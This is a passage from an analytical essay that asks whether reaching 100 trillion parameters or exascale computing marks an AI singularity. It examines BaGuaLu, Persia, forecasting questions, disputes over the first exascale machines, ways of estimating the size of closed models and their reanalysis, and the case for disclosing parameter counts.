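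Brock attributes the serious reply to the psychologist Charles Spearman. In 1904 Spearman found that children's scores on different mental tests were correlated, and inferred that the tests shared a common factor. This is good evidence that one can rank people's general ability to some extent, but it does not show that amounts of it can be added together.

A better answer is that a singularity does not require intelligence to be a single quantity. According to Hutter's summary, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that many separate capacities go with intelligence, and any of them might explode. The time a research project takes and the computation needed for a given result are ordinary quantities. Good's feedback loop depends mainly on comparisons, because each machine has to design one better than itself. Similarly, a mineralogist can establish that diamond scratches glass without knowing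 how many times harder it is. Brock's objection is stronger against claims that one model is ten times as intelligent as another, or that 100 trillion parameters hold a brain's worth of intelligence.

### The pace of people and organisations

Another reason to doubt that there is an onset is that society may change slowly even after models become capable. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in capabilities, will limit how fast society changes. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Unlike people who stop the argument there, they want to know how to make the trials faster.

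Narayanan and Kapoor had taken a similar position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. If they are right, a sudden advance in a laboratory would reach hospitals, courts and factories at different times over many years, so life would not change on any single date, whatever the size of the model behind the advance.

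The best evidence comes from software, where AI has advanced furthest. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases, the packaged versions meant for users.

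Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the stages that people still do, such as reviewing code. They estimate that AI output is a poor substitute for human effort at those stages, so that even unlimited automatic coding would raise final output by a limited amount. They found more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use during the first three months after launch.

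The study does not cover software that companies write for their own use or sell to other companies. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, partly fill that gap with data on 718 firms. They too found that gains in coding only partly reached final output. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and more of the changes needed revision.

Other data are more favourable to AI. Goedecke (2026), in *AI is driving a boom in modestly successful software projects*, compared about twenty marketplaces and plugin directories before and after coding agents became common. The number of modestly successful projects had roughly doubled, but the number of very successful ones had not really grown. Both findings could be true if a few hits account for most of the total use. The bottleneck may also loosen, as MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that the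 GitHub study's researchers expect better AI to relieve it. So the 30% figure describes the tools of the past few years and does not set a lasting limit.

### Warning signs of a gradual process

A process without a sharp beginning can still have useful markers. The risk of a heart attack rises smoothly with blood pressure, yet doctors treat patients above a chosen cut-off. The cut-off is useful because doctors have seen what happened to many earlier patients. A threshold for a one-off event such as the singularity can't be based on earlier cases. But a rising rate of progress would give people a reason to prepare, even if nobody could say when the singularity began.

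Kapoor and colleagues accept this. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and they want early warning of it.

Slow adoption elsewhere also does little to slow research inside an AI company. The company can use a new model on the day it finishes training, without waiting for customers, regulators or clinical trials. Kendiukhov's model leaves out the rest of the economy, because the AI's own level drives its growth. Slow adoption is therefore a strong argument against a sudden onset of accelerating change across society, but a much weaker one against an intelligence explosion in Good's sense, which could be well under way before economic statistics showed anything unusual. Slow adoption could still hinder such an explosion by reducing the revenue AI companies need to buy chips.

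AI companies have human bottlenecks too, and code review is probably one of them. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they first tested whether agents could conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests regularly with better models, and a run of accepted papers would be a warning sign that does not require knowing any model's size.

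## What happened when 100 trillion parameters and exascale were reached

Engineers have already passed both proposed thresholds. In 2021 two teams ran models with 100 trillion parameters or more, and in 2022 the official ranking of supercomputers included an exascale machine for the first time. Neither event led to anything like a singularity. How much that counts against the brain-size threshold depends on what kind of models the two teams ran.

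### BaGuaLu

Researchers from Tsinghua University, Alibaba and other Chinese institutions built BaGuaLu, a training system for a supercomputer in Wuxi called the New Generation Sunway, or OceanLight. Its largest model, from April 2021, had 173.9 trillion parameters and ran on 96,000 nodes, each with one processor and its own memory. The team presented the work a year later at a conference on parallel programming.

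It was a mixture-of-experts model with 96,000 experts in each layer but only three layers. GPT-3, which is about a thousandth of the size, has 96 layers. One expert from each of the three layers comes to

173.9 × 10^12 ÷ 96,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10^9 parameters.

If the model sent each token to one expert per layer, it had about 1.8 billion active parameters, not many more than GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. With two experts per layer, the figure would be 3.6 billion.

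The training data held 17.5 billion tokens, about one for every 10,000 parameters. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a dense model of this size would need about 200,000 times as many tokens. If each token went to one expert and the tokens were divided evenly, each expert would see about 180,000 tokens in a pass through the data, roughly the length of a long novel. Training would have to set the expert's 600 million parameters from that text.

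The largest model ran at 230 petaflops, or 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 4% of the theoretical peak of 96,000 such processors at the precision common in AI. One pass through the data with 1.8 billion active parameters takes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, which would have taken about 14 minutes at that speed. Training the European Commission's 3.8-billion-parameter example used about 400 times as much compute as this pass. The hard part was evidently storing so many experts and moving tokens between them.

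The loss curve in the team's paper plots the error of a smaller version, with 1.93 trillion parameters, over 500 training steps. It shows that the system could learn at that size, but 500 steps are too few to show much about what a finished model could do, and the curve provides no evidence about a model 90 times larger.

The researchers have described the largest model in different ways. Ma and Zhai write in *BaGuaLu* that the system can train models of 14.5 trillion parameters at over 10^18 FLOP/s and "has the capability to train" one of 174 trillion. But the Chinese abstract of *Challenges and Measures for Efficient Training of Trillion-Parameter Pre-Trained Models* (Ma, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) says that they trained a model of that size. Both statements can be true, since even a few steps count as training.

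Newspapers made much stronger claims. The South China Morning Post's *China supercomputer achieves global first with ‘brain-scale’ AI model* said the supercomputer had run a model "as sophisticated as a human brain" that could be used in self-driving vehicles and facial recognition. The Independent's *China achieves ‘brain-scale’ AI with latest supercomputer* repeated the comparison with the brain's synapses. The Decoder's *China researches brain-scale AI* was more careful, distinguishing the 1.93-trillion-parameter model the team had trained from the two larger sizes, which the team had only shown to be possible.

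The claim that the model had 173.9 trillion parameters is credible, because the machine appears to have had enough memory to hold them. The hardware figures in *How China Made An Exascale Supercomputer Out Of Old 14 Nanometer Tech*, from the trade publication The Next Platform, give 96 gigabytes per node. At that size, 96,000 nodes hold 9.2 million gigabytes, or about 53 bytes per parameter. A 16-bit number takes two bytes, and common training methods need around 16 bytes per parameter for all the values they keep. The article nevertheless doubted that the model would fit. It scaled up from the 14.5-trillion-parameter run and estimated a maximum of 49.5 trillion parameters on a larger machine at 16-bit precision. That estimate seems to assume that the smaller model had filled the memory, which the article's own figures suggest it had not.

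In October 2026 a group including Zhai published a successor, *BaGuaLu-2* (Zhai, Guo and colleagues, 2026). *BaGuaLu-2* describes training a model with 1.04 trillion parameters on 12,288 graphics processors at over 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The model is 167 times smaller than BaGuaLu's largest but was trained at almost nine times as many operations per second. It has as many parameters in total as Kimi K2, a Chinese model with 32.6 billion active parameters. That is about 18 times as many active parameters as BaGuaLu's largest model would have had with one expert per layer. After five years, these researchers were using far more computation per token and far fewer parameters in total.

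### Persia

The other model of 2021 was a recommender system, a program that picks the next video or advertisement a person sees. *Persia* (Lian, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) describes a training system scaled up to 100 trillion parameters. Most of the researchers were at the Chinese video company Kuaishou.

A recommender predicts, for example, whether a user will click on a video. It identifies both mainly by ID numbers, which contain no information about the user's taste or the video's content. So the designers give each ID its own row of numbers in a lookup table, and training adjusts the row until it captures something useful about that user or video. To make a prediction, the program looks up the relevant rows and passes them to an ordinary neural network, along with any other information it has.

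In the largest test, each row had 128 numbers, so a billion users and a billion videos would need 256 billion parameters. Designers also add rows for combinations of place and video, because a video may be popular in one city and not in another. Combining 10,000 places with 100 million videos makes 10^12 pairs, which at 128 numbers each take 128 trillion parameters. The computation barely grows, because the program still looks up only a few rows at a time.

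Lian and colleagues reached 100 trillion parameters by doubling the size of a table four times, starting from 6.25 trillion parameters. The neural network that made the predictions had only 12 million parameters and stayed the same throughout. To fill the table, they added random IDs to a public set of 44 million records of advertising traffic. The final table had about 780 billion rows, some 18,000 for every record in the original data, so most rows probably received little or no training. The test measured how many examples per second the system could process, not whether the predictions got better, and random IDs could hardly have improved them.

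The largest model they trained on real data had 2 trillion parameters in its table and 34 million in its network. It predicted how Kuaishou's users would respond to videos and scored 72.63% on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

Lian and colleagues report that each big increase in the size of recommenders had brought a significant gain in quality, and that losing even 0.1% in accuracy might cost a company on the order of a million dollars. But a recommender's table can grow because the company has more users, and that doesn't give the program any new kind of ability.

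### How forecasters counted

In February 2020, before either team reached this milestone, Matthew Barnett posted the question *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026?* on the forecasting site Metaculus (Barnett, 2020). Metaculus resolved it as Yes on 28 March 2022, nearly four years before the deadline, when forecasters put the chance at 90%. Persia had been public for four months, and the BaGuaLu team was about to present its work. The timing suggests that BaGuaLu prompted the resolution, though either model fits the wording of the question's title.

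Metaculus then asked about dense models separately in *Will a dense machine learning model with at least 100 trillion parameters* (2023), which had the same deadline, the start of 2026. Forecasters gave it a 28% chance at one point and 15% in late 2025. Wright and colleagues still put the largest models at about 10^12 parameters in April 2026, roughly a hundredth of the threshold, so the correct answer is almost certainly No. Researchers had passed 100 trillion parameters in 2021, but not with a dense model.

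*An AI model with 100 trillion parameters exists* was a play-money prediction market on whether there would be such a model by the end of 2025. A comment there gave the record as 10 trillion, without counting BaGuaLu or Persia. Someone asked whether it would count to merge 1,400 copies of Llama 2, a freely available model from Meta, into a mixture-of-experts model that used two copies at a time, and then train it a little. The reply was yes, if the total reached 100 trillion. The largest Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters, so 1,400 copies make 98 trillion and the builder would need 29 more, yet the merged model would contain almost no information that isn't in a single copy.

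### The first exascale machines

The date of the first exascale computer also depends on what counts.

| Date | Machine | Basis of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Summit, United States | Reduced precision, while analysing genetic data |
| March 2020 | Folding@home | Many volunteers' computers working together |
| June 2020 | Fugaku, Japan | A benchmark that allows lower precision |
| March 2021 | Two Chinese machines | The standard 64-bit benchmark, according to an unnamed source |
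| May 2022 | Frontier, United States | The standard 64-bit benchmark, in the official ranking |

Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, is usually considered the first exascale computer. TOP500's *ORNL's Frontier First to Break the Exaflop Ceiling* (2022) gives its speed as 1.102 × 10^18 FLOP/s and calls it the first true exascale machine. TOP500 compiles the official ranking, but only from results that owners submit.

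China probably reached exascale first. The Next Platform's *Why Did China Keep Its Exascale Supercomputers Quiet?* cites a source who confirmed that two Chinese systems had reached it on the standard benchmark in March 2021. Tom's Hardware's *China Builds Brain-Scale AI Model Using ExaFLOPS Supercomputer* objects that the claim for OceanLight has been "largely debunked", because its users had lowered the precision for a prize-winning calculation. The lower precision means only that this calculation does not prove 64-bit exascale speed. By The Next Platform's figures, the 107,520 processors in OceanLight's largest known test had a theoretical 64-bit peak of 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s, high enough to make a sustained exaflop possible. In 2026, Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer, ending El Capitan's reign* reported that specialists had long believed China had exascale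 hardware years before it submitted any for ranking.

Three more exascale machines joined Frontier on the TOP500 list in 2024 and 2025. According to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*, the fifth, China's LineShine, took first place in June 2026 with a speed of about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The top ten was unchanged in the November list (TOP500, 2026).

The ranking is a poor guide to AI computing, however, because the big cloud companies do not submit their systems. The Express Tribune (2026) quotes the policy researcher Jimmy Goodrich as saying that LineShine "would not crack the top five" if they did. AI developers are already far beyond exascale. A machine running at a sustained 10^18 FLOP/s would have taken 16 years to train Grok 4. To finish in 100 days, xAI would have needed the sustained speed of 58 such machines.

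An exascale machine also doesn't have to produce enormous models. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Intel's engineers trained language models from scratch on Aurora, the second American machine on the list. They trained a dense model of 1 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model of 7 billion on 4 trillion tokens each. Their largest model had 220 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active, and they stopped training it after 100 billion tokens. They never used more than about a tenth of the machine.

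### What the crossings do to the claim

BaGuaLu's largest model is a convenient test because it passed both thresholds at once. It had more parameters than the brain has synapses, on the usual estimate, and ran on a machine that was probably exascale. The result of the test depends on whether "mark" means define the singularity, cause it, be necessary for it or tend to accompany it.

If the singularity is defined as starting at 10^14 parameters, it began in April 2021; if it is defined as starting at exascale, it began between 2018 and 2022. Hardly anyone uses the word this way. Clark dated the start to 2026, and Altman announced it that year, but neither did so because a model had reached a certain size. The parameter definition doesn't capture what people wanted the word for, since a three-layer network was enough to meet it.

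These cases are even stronger evidence against the causal reading. If 10^14 parameters were enough to set off a singularity, BaGuaLu or Persia should have done so. A model that no longer runs cannot set one off later, except through the research it inspired, so it doesn't help to argue that the effect takes more than five years. Exascale machines have not set one off either, and have mostly done ordinary scientific work. None of this counts against the weaker claim that size contributes to ability when data and training keep pace, because in these models they did not.

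Nothing can now refute the claim that 100 trillion parameters are a necessary condition for the singularity, because models above that threshold already exist. Read literally, the condition has been met since 2021 and can no longer rule anything out. Developers do seem to need exascale speed to train leading models in a reasonable time, but they now have many times more, so it can't help date what comes next either.

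The remaining claim is that the threshold tends to accompany the singularity. The threshold has been crossed twice, and neither crossing came with a singularity, so no case supports the claim. It could still be defended if crossings were becoming more common as AI advanced. Instead, the BaGuaLu researchers moved to far fewer parameters, and Kimi K2, the largest language model that anyone could download in November 2025, had about a trillion.

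### A dense, fully trained, general model

Defenders of the brain-size threshold can reply that nobody had such models in mind. BaGuaLu's model was trained on barely any data, Persia's was a table of random IDs, and neither used more than a small fraction of its parameters at once. Defenders can say that only a dense, fully trained model that can do many kinds of tasks should count. This reply is more than an excuse after the fact, because both models had already run when Knowles argued for the threshold in March 2022, yet he gave the size of the largest networks as about a trillion parameters. He either had not heard of them or did not think they counted.

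Of the three added conditions, "dense" keeps the proposal a matter of size, but in effect replaces total parameters with active ones. BaGuaLu then falls from 174 trillion parameters to a few billion, and Persia to little more than its 12-million-parameter network. This fits badly with the brain comparison that produced the threshold. Only a small share of the brain's neurons fire strongly at any moment, so a count of all its synapses is more like a total than an active count. Developers have also largely abandoned dense designs for their biggest models, so a strictly dense model with 10^14 parameters may never exist, however AI develops. If Kimi K2's proportions held, a model with 10^14 active parameters would have about 3 × 10^15 in total, 30 times the number of synapses in the brain.

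Whether a model is "fully trained" depends on the amount of data as well as the number of parameters. If a defender specifies 20 tokens per parameter, the criterion for a dense model is equivalent to about 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP of training compute, provided that nobody trains a smaller model for longer. This is still a criterion of scale that developers can check before testing the model. But parameter count alone is no longer enough, and the position is close to the view that training compute is the better measure.

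"General" could also refer to something developers can check in advance, such as training on text and images from many fields. More likely, people will want to see the model succeed at many tasks, which is a test of ability. The prediction market *Weights in largest open-weight AI model before July 2026?* (2025) has the same problem. Its question is only about size, but its rules accept only models that are "pretty good" and exclude an upload of 100 trillion random weights. The exclusion is sensible, but it means somebody has to judge a model's quality before counting its parameters.

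Two imaginary cases show whether size still matters in the repaired criterion. In the first, a model with 2 trillion parameters takes over AI research and progress runs away. A defender of the criterion who accepts this as the singularity no longer treats size as necessary. One who doesn't is using "singularity" to mean a parameter count, whatever happens. In the second, a developer trains a dense model of 10^14 parameters on 2 × 10^15 varied tokens, and it turns out only somewhat better than its predecessors. If the defender accepts this as a refutation, the criterion still depends on size. If the defender replies that the model can't have been fully trained or general, the criterion depends only on ability.

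### What would settle it

Defenders of the claim could make it testable by specifying, before anyone builds the model, whether only active parameters count, how many tokens each parameter needs, which kinds of data make a model general, and what should happen after the model crosses the threshold and how soon.

Even then, a single impressive model would not show that its size produced its abilities, because it would also have used more compute than any model before it. A better experiment would hold compute constant. Training a dense model of 10^14 parameters on 2 × 10^15 tokens takes as many operations as training one of 10^13 parameters on ten times as much data. If the larger model could do AI research on its own and the smaller one could not, that would be good evidence that its size was special. If the two differed only slightly, as smooth scaling laws would lead one to expect, the result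 would give no reason to posit a threshold at brain size.

Each of those runs would need about 2,400 times the training compute of Grok 4. If the compute used by leading models kept growing fivefold a year, a company could do one around 2030, though it would have to find over 50 times as many tokens as the 36 trillion in the European Commission's example. Researchers can already make the same comparison with much smaller models. Their results could not rule out a jump at 10^14 parameters, but if size made little difference at every smaller scale, the only reason to expect a jump there would be that the brain has roughly that many synapses.

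## Whether anyone outside a company can tell how large its models are

A parameter count can serve as a marker only if somebody can observe it. Anyone can count the parameters of a model they can download, but for most of the strongest models, outsiders have only rumours and rough estimates. The estimates for a single model can differ more than fivefold.

### What developers publish

Releasing a model's weights reveals its size, because the files contain every parameter. A company that offers a model only through an app or a paid interface can keep its size secret, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do with their leading models. Some companies do both, such as Google, which publishes the sizes of its downloadable Gemma models but not of Gemini.

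The largest published figure for a leading language model comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model card for its *Kimi K3*, released in July 2026, lists 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones. The page for its successor, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, gives the same total. A news report by 刘 (2026), *3万亿级参数规模，全球最大开源AI大模型上新*, called this successor the world's largest open model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as "3T-class", which rounds its size up by 200 billion parameters, more than GPT-3 had in total.

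Kimi K3 has 2.8 times as many parameters as the model the company described a year earlier in *Kimi K2* (2025). A rival, DeepSeek (2026), released a preview of its V4 models in April, and the largest, V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. K3 would have to be about 36 times as large to reach 100 trillion parameters.

Anyone with enough storage can check the parameter count of an open-weight model. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) gives the size of K3.1 Pro's files as about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter and about 1.4 terabytes at half a byte. Calculating the number of parameters from the file size therefore requires knowing how many bytes each parameter takes.

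The same article reports that K3.1 Pro came first among models with downloadable weights on Agent Arena, which ranks models by how well they handle real users' tasks. It came thirteenth overall, so all twelve models above it were closed. If a model of a certain size were about to set off a singularity, it would probably be a closed model like these, or one that its developer had not released.

Secrecy about model sizes already makes some disputes hard to settle. Todd suggested that an increase in size, perhaps fivefold, could explain much of the jump in the ability of Anthropic's models in spring 2026. Anthropic could confirm or refute this by publishing the model sizes before and after the jump, but outsiders have to argue from indirect evidence.

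### The rumour about GPT-4

The best-known claim about a closed model's size appears to have been far off. In August 2021, the month Cerebras announced its "brain-scale" system, its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, told Wired that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters. He said he had learned this from talking to OpenAI and that the model would not be ready for several years.

Feldman was describing a future product of another company, whose plans may have changed. He also had a commercial reason to expect giant models, since Cerebras was selling a system that could store 120 trillion parameters. But his figure matched the usual estimate of the number of synapses in the brain, and it spread widely. By early 2023, people were sharing a chart that showed GPT-3 as a small dot beside an enormous circle for GPT-4.

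Asked about the chart in a January 2023 interview with the newsletter StrictlyVC, Altman called it "complete bullshit" but did not give the correct figure. When OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, it left the model's size out of the technical report, citing competition and safety. A later rumour puts GPT-4 at about 1.8 trillion parameters, less than a fiftieth of Feldman's figure, but OpenAI has not confirmed it.

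Readers could have ruled out a dense, fully trained model of the rumoured size by estimating its training compute, which would have been thousands of times that of Grok 4, a model released two years after GPT-4. But the rumour did not specify the kind of model, and BaGuaLu had already shown that engineers could run a barely trained mixture-of-experts model that large.

### Estimating size from obscure facts

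In April 2026 Bojie Li, the chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, published a way to estimate the size of a closed model by asking it questions. Li (2026) has since revised the method in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. It relies on a model having to store arbitrary facts, such as the year a particular museum opened, because it can't work them out as it can the answer to a sum.

Information theory sets a minimum number of bits for storing such a fact. If a founding year could be any of about 500 years, recording it takes about 9 bits, since 2^9 is 512. Earlier experiments found that language models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so each founding year takes up the equivalent of two to five parameters. A model that stores more such facts must therefore have more parameters.

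Nobody can test a model on every fact, so Li used a sample of 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. One easy question is which lake is the largest in Africa. Harder ones are when a little-known university was founded, or what a certain computer scientist works on. Li sorted the questions into tiers by testing them on six reference models of increasing size. A question belongs to the fourth tier, for example, if the fourth model answers it correctly and the third does not. The seventh tier contains the questions that none of the six models could answer.

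Li then tested 89 open models of known size and fitted a straight line:

score = 0.147 × log₁₀(parameters in billions) + 0.132.

To estimate the size of a closed model, one runs the formula backwards. A score of 0.718, for example, gives

log₁₀(parameters in billions) = (0.718 − 0.132) ÷ 0.147 ≈ 3.99,

or about 9.7 trillion parameters. That was Li's first estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The first estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.3 trillion.

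Because the formula uses a logarithm, small errors in the score become large errors in the estimated size. On this line, an extra 4.4 percentage points doubles the estimate, and an extra ten points multiplies it by 4.8. Li also extended the line well beyond the data, since the largest open model in the sample had 1.6 trillion parameters.

### The reanalysis

Two researchers who post on the forum LessWrong as Sturb and LawrenceC soon repeated the work and found that the estimates depended heavily on a scoring choice that the original paper described wrongly (Benjamin and Lawrence, 2026, *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*).

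In the original scoring, a correct answer earned one point, a refusal earned nothing and a wrong answer lost a point. A model that guessed badly could therefore get a negative score for a whole tier. According to the paper, such scores stayed negative, but the code raised them to zero. This mainly helped small models, which tend to guess when they don't know the answer. Without the adjustment, the average score of models below 1 billion parameters fell from about 0.05 to −0.39, while that of models above 500 billion fell only from 0.57 to 0.51.

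The gap in scores between small and large models was therefore much wider than it had seemed, so each extra point corresponded to a smaller increase in size. A closed model that scored ten points above an open one would now be estimated at about 2.3 times its size, down from 4.8 times under the original line.

Benjamin and Lawrence also judged 131 of the 1,400 questions (9.4%) to be ambiguous or to have wrong answers. For example, Greenland was the only accepted answer to a question about which country Cape Simpson is in, though Alaska and Antarctica also have Cape Simpsons. About a quarter of the questions on computer scientists concerned names that several researchers share.

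After both corrections, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence do not present this as the model's true size, about which they say they are quite uncertain. They take the size of the drop as evidence that the method is unreliable for closed models. The 90% interval around their corrected estimate for GPT-5.5 Pro ran from about 260 billion to 8.4 trillion parameters.

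Li accepted most of the criticism in a reply below the post. AI agents had produced the paper, the code and the questions in about four days, and nobody had reviewed them before publication. Li tried different combinations of scoring rules and open models, got estimates for GPT-5.5 ranging from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, and concluded that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models".

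The results for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro matter even more for the brain-size threshold. Estimates of its size ranged from 6.4 to 40.8 trillion parameters, and the estimate was about 163 trillion with the original scoring and only the questions drawn from the database Wikidata. The highest figure isn't credible, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the reference models used to set the tiers, which inflates its score. Even so, an analyst who made these choices in good faith could have announced that a commercial model had passed 100 trillion parameters.

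### What the revised paper claims

The current version of Li's paper no longer penalises wrong answers, which removes the problem of negative scores. It drops 89 faulty questions and fits the line to 93 open models. It also reports a 90% interval of about a factor of three in each direction for every closed model.

| Analysis | Wrong answers | Questions used | Estimate for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
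| Li, first version | Lose a point, but no tier can fall below zero | 1,400 | 9.7 trillion |
| Benjamin and Lawrence | Lose a point, with no lower limit | 1,269 | About 1.5 trillion |
| Li, revised version | Score nothing | 1,311 | About 4.7 trillion (1.5 to 15.1 trillion) |

The new estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 1.6 trillion parameters, less than a third of the original, with an interval from 0.5 to 5.1 trillion. Li now presents the results as a model's "effective knowledge capacity", which is good enough for orders of magnitude and rough rankings but not for precise counts.

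The method works fairly well on open models. When Li left each one out in turn and predicted its size from the others, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two. But some were far off. The method estimated about 490 billion parameters for a model that has 70 billion, and 18 billion for one that has 109 billion.

Refusals cause a particular problem with closed models, because a model that declines to answer scores no better than one that doesn't know. The estimates for Claude Opus without extended thinking fall from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. Li doesn't think the models shrank that much, because the later versions refuse far more often, and treats the later estimates as lower bounds.

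This limitation applies more widely, because a model's knowledge can only set a lower bound on its parameter count. BaGuaLu's largest model, for example, had so little training that it would probably have looked tiny on this test. The upper ends of Li's intervals therefore hold only if companies train closed models in much the same way as the open ones used for the fit. If they do, no leading closed model in the table is near the threshold, since the highest upper end, for GPT-5.5 Pro, is about 17 trillion. This is fairly good evidence about ordinary products, but it doesn't tell us anything about an unusual or badly trained model.

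The method is also of little use for testing Todd's suggestion of a fivefold increase. If two estimates are each uncertain by a factor of about three and their errors are independent, their ratio is uncertain by a factor of about five.

Kimi K3 now makes a good test possible. Li's analysis included only a few open models with a trillion parameters or more, and K3 is newer than any model in it. On the revised line, a model with K3's 2.8 trillion parameters should answer about 79% of the questions correctly. If K3 scored close to that, the estimates for the largest closed models would be more credible.

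### Estimating size from price and speed

The older method, which researchers call inference economics, estimates a model's size from how fast a company serves it and what the company charges. Epoch AI has used this method.

A model's chips have to read its active parameters from memory to produce each token. Suppose a server can read 40 terabytes a second and each parameter takes one byte. A model with 104 billion active parameters, like Kimi K3, could give one user at most about 385 tokens a second. If an outsider measures 100 tokens a second from a closed model on such a server, the model can have at most about 400 billion active parameters.

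But an outsider usually doesn't know which server the company uses or how many bytes each parameter takes up. With half a byte per parameter, the limit doubles to 800 billion, and it doubles again if the company spreads the model over twice as many chips. The model could also be far below the limit, because companies process many users' requests together, which makes better use of the chips but slows each reply.

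Price gives a similar clue. By the rule of 2 operations per active parameter per token, a model with 104 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^17 operations to process a million tokens. A chip that does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour could do this for about 29 cents, ignoring delays in reading memory. If a company charged $3, it might be selling a model of that size at ten times the cost of computation, or a model ten times as large at no profit.

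Li says such estimates are uncertain by more than a factor of two because outsiders don't know what hardware a company uses or how it serves the model. Benjamin and Lawrence cite unknown profit margins as another source of uncertainty.

The two methods also measure different things, because speed and price depend mostly on active parameters, while knowledge depends more on total parameters. Among the open mixture-of-experts models in Li's revised analysis, total parameters explained about 67% of the variation in scores, and active parameters explained 41%. Benjamin and Lawrence think this comparison exaggerates the difference, because most of these models have similar numbers of active parameters, but they agree that the total is the better predictor. For a model like Kimi K3, a perfect estimate from speed would therefore be about 100 billion parameters, and one from factual knowledge would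 be 2.8 trillion. Li suggests combining the methods, which could narrow the range, but only if the analyst keeps the active and total counts separate.

### What to count

Even if a company published everything about its models, people would still have to decide which number to compare with 100 trillion. That threshold is 36 times Kimi K3's total parameter count and about 960 times its active parameter count. The total is the closer equivalent of a synapse count.

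It also isn't always clear whether two products are the same model. Li compared the mistakes that pairs of models make on obscure facts. When GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 56% of the time, while models from different companies hardly ever did. The two products probably use the same parameters, with Pro spending more computation on each answer, in which case adding their sizes together would count the same parameters twice.

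Other products combine several models. The comparison table that 问舟 reproduces lists results for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra "w/ fallback", meaning that another model handles some requests. The user sees one assistant, but its parameters belong to at least two networks. If those networks are different, their combined total counts distinct parameters. The larger total doesn't necessarily make the assistant more capable, because both networks may have learned much the same things.

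Companies also run many copies of a model at once. Thirty-six copies of Kimi K3 hold 100.8 trillion parameters in total, so a company running 35 could pass the threshold by starting one more. At half a byte per parameter, the 36 copies would need about 50 terabytes of memory. But like the merged copies of Llama 2, they hold no more information than one copy, and adding up their parameters does not give the size of a single larger model.

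Copies still matter because thousands of agents can divide up a research project, run experiments in parallel and check one another's results. In the equation for automated AI research, more copies mean more research effort, even though the number of distinct parameters stays the same. Each agent also works with its own instructions, notes and search results, which the parameter count doesn't include. The amount of computing power a large group of agents uses and the amount of work it finishes are better measures of its power than its parameter count.

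A defender of the brain-size threshold should probably count the distinct parameters of a single trained network, because that is the closest equivalent of one brain. This makes the count clear, but the count would not change if a company went from ten AI researchers to ten million.

### What disclosure would settle

A developer would have to disclose how many distinct parameters each of its large models has, how many are active for each token and how many tokens the model was trained on. This would include models it uses only internally. It would also have to say which products combine several models. These figures would fit in a short table. They would reveal something about a model's design and cost, which is presumably why companies keep them secret, but nobody could rebuild the model from them.

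Companies benefit commercially from appearing to have the largest model, so an announcement alone would not establish a model's size. An independent auditor could count the parameters in the stored files without publishing them, and could check that the company's servers run those files. METR's work at Anthropic shows that a company can give outsiders access to confidential data, but may then redact much of what they find.

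The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to record each model's architecture and number of parameters, and to give this information to the EU's AI Office on request. It does not require them to publish the number, so the Office could learn that a model had passed 100 trillion parameters without the public knowing.

Companies could also help by publishing the sizes of models they have retired. Competitors would learn little from the size of GPT-4 today, but researchers could use it to test their estimation methods on a closed model. So far, they have had to test these methods almost entirely on open models.

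## Whether ability follows the number of parameters

Even a fully public parameter count would be a useful marker only if ability rose with it. In 2020 researchers had good reason to think it did, because they had found formulas linking a language model's size to its error, and each generation of models was larger and better than the last. Developers have since found many ways to improve a model without enlarging it, although in late 2026 one group argued again for the importance of size.

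### The scaling law

Language models learn by predicting the next token. Researchers measure their error as a loss, which is low when a model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, described the loss L of a model with N parameters after training on D tokens as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

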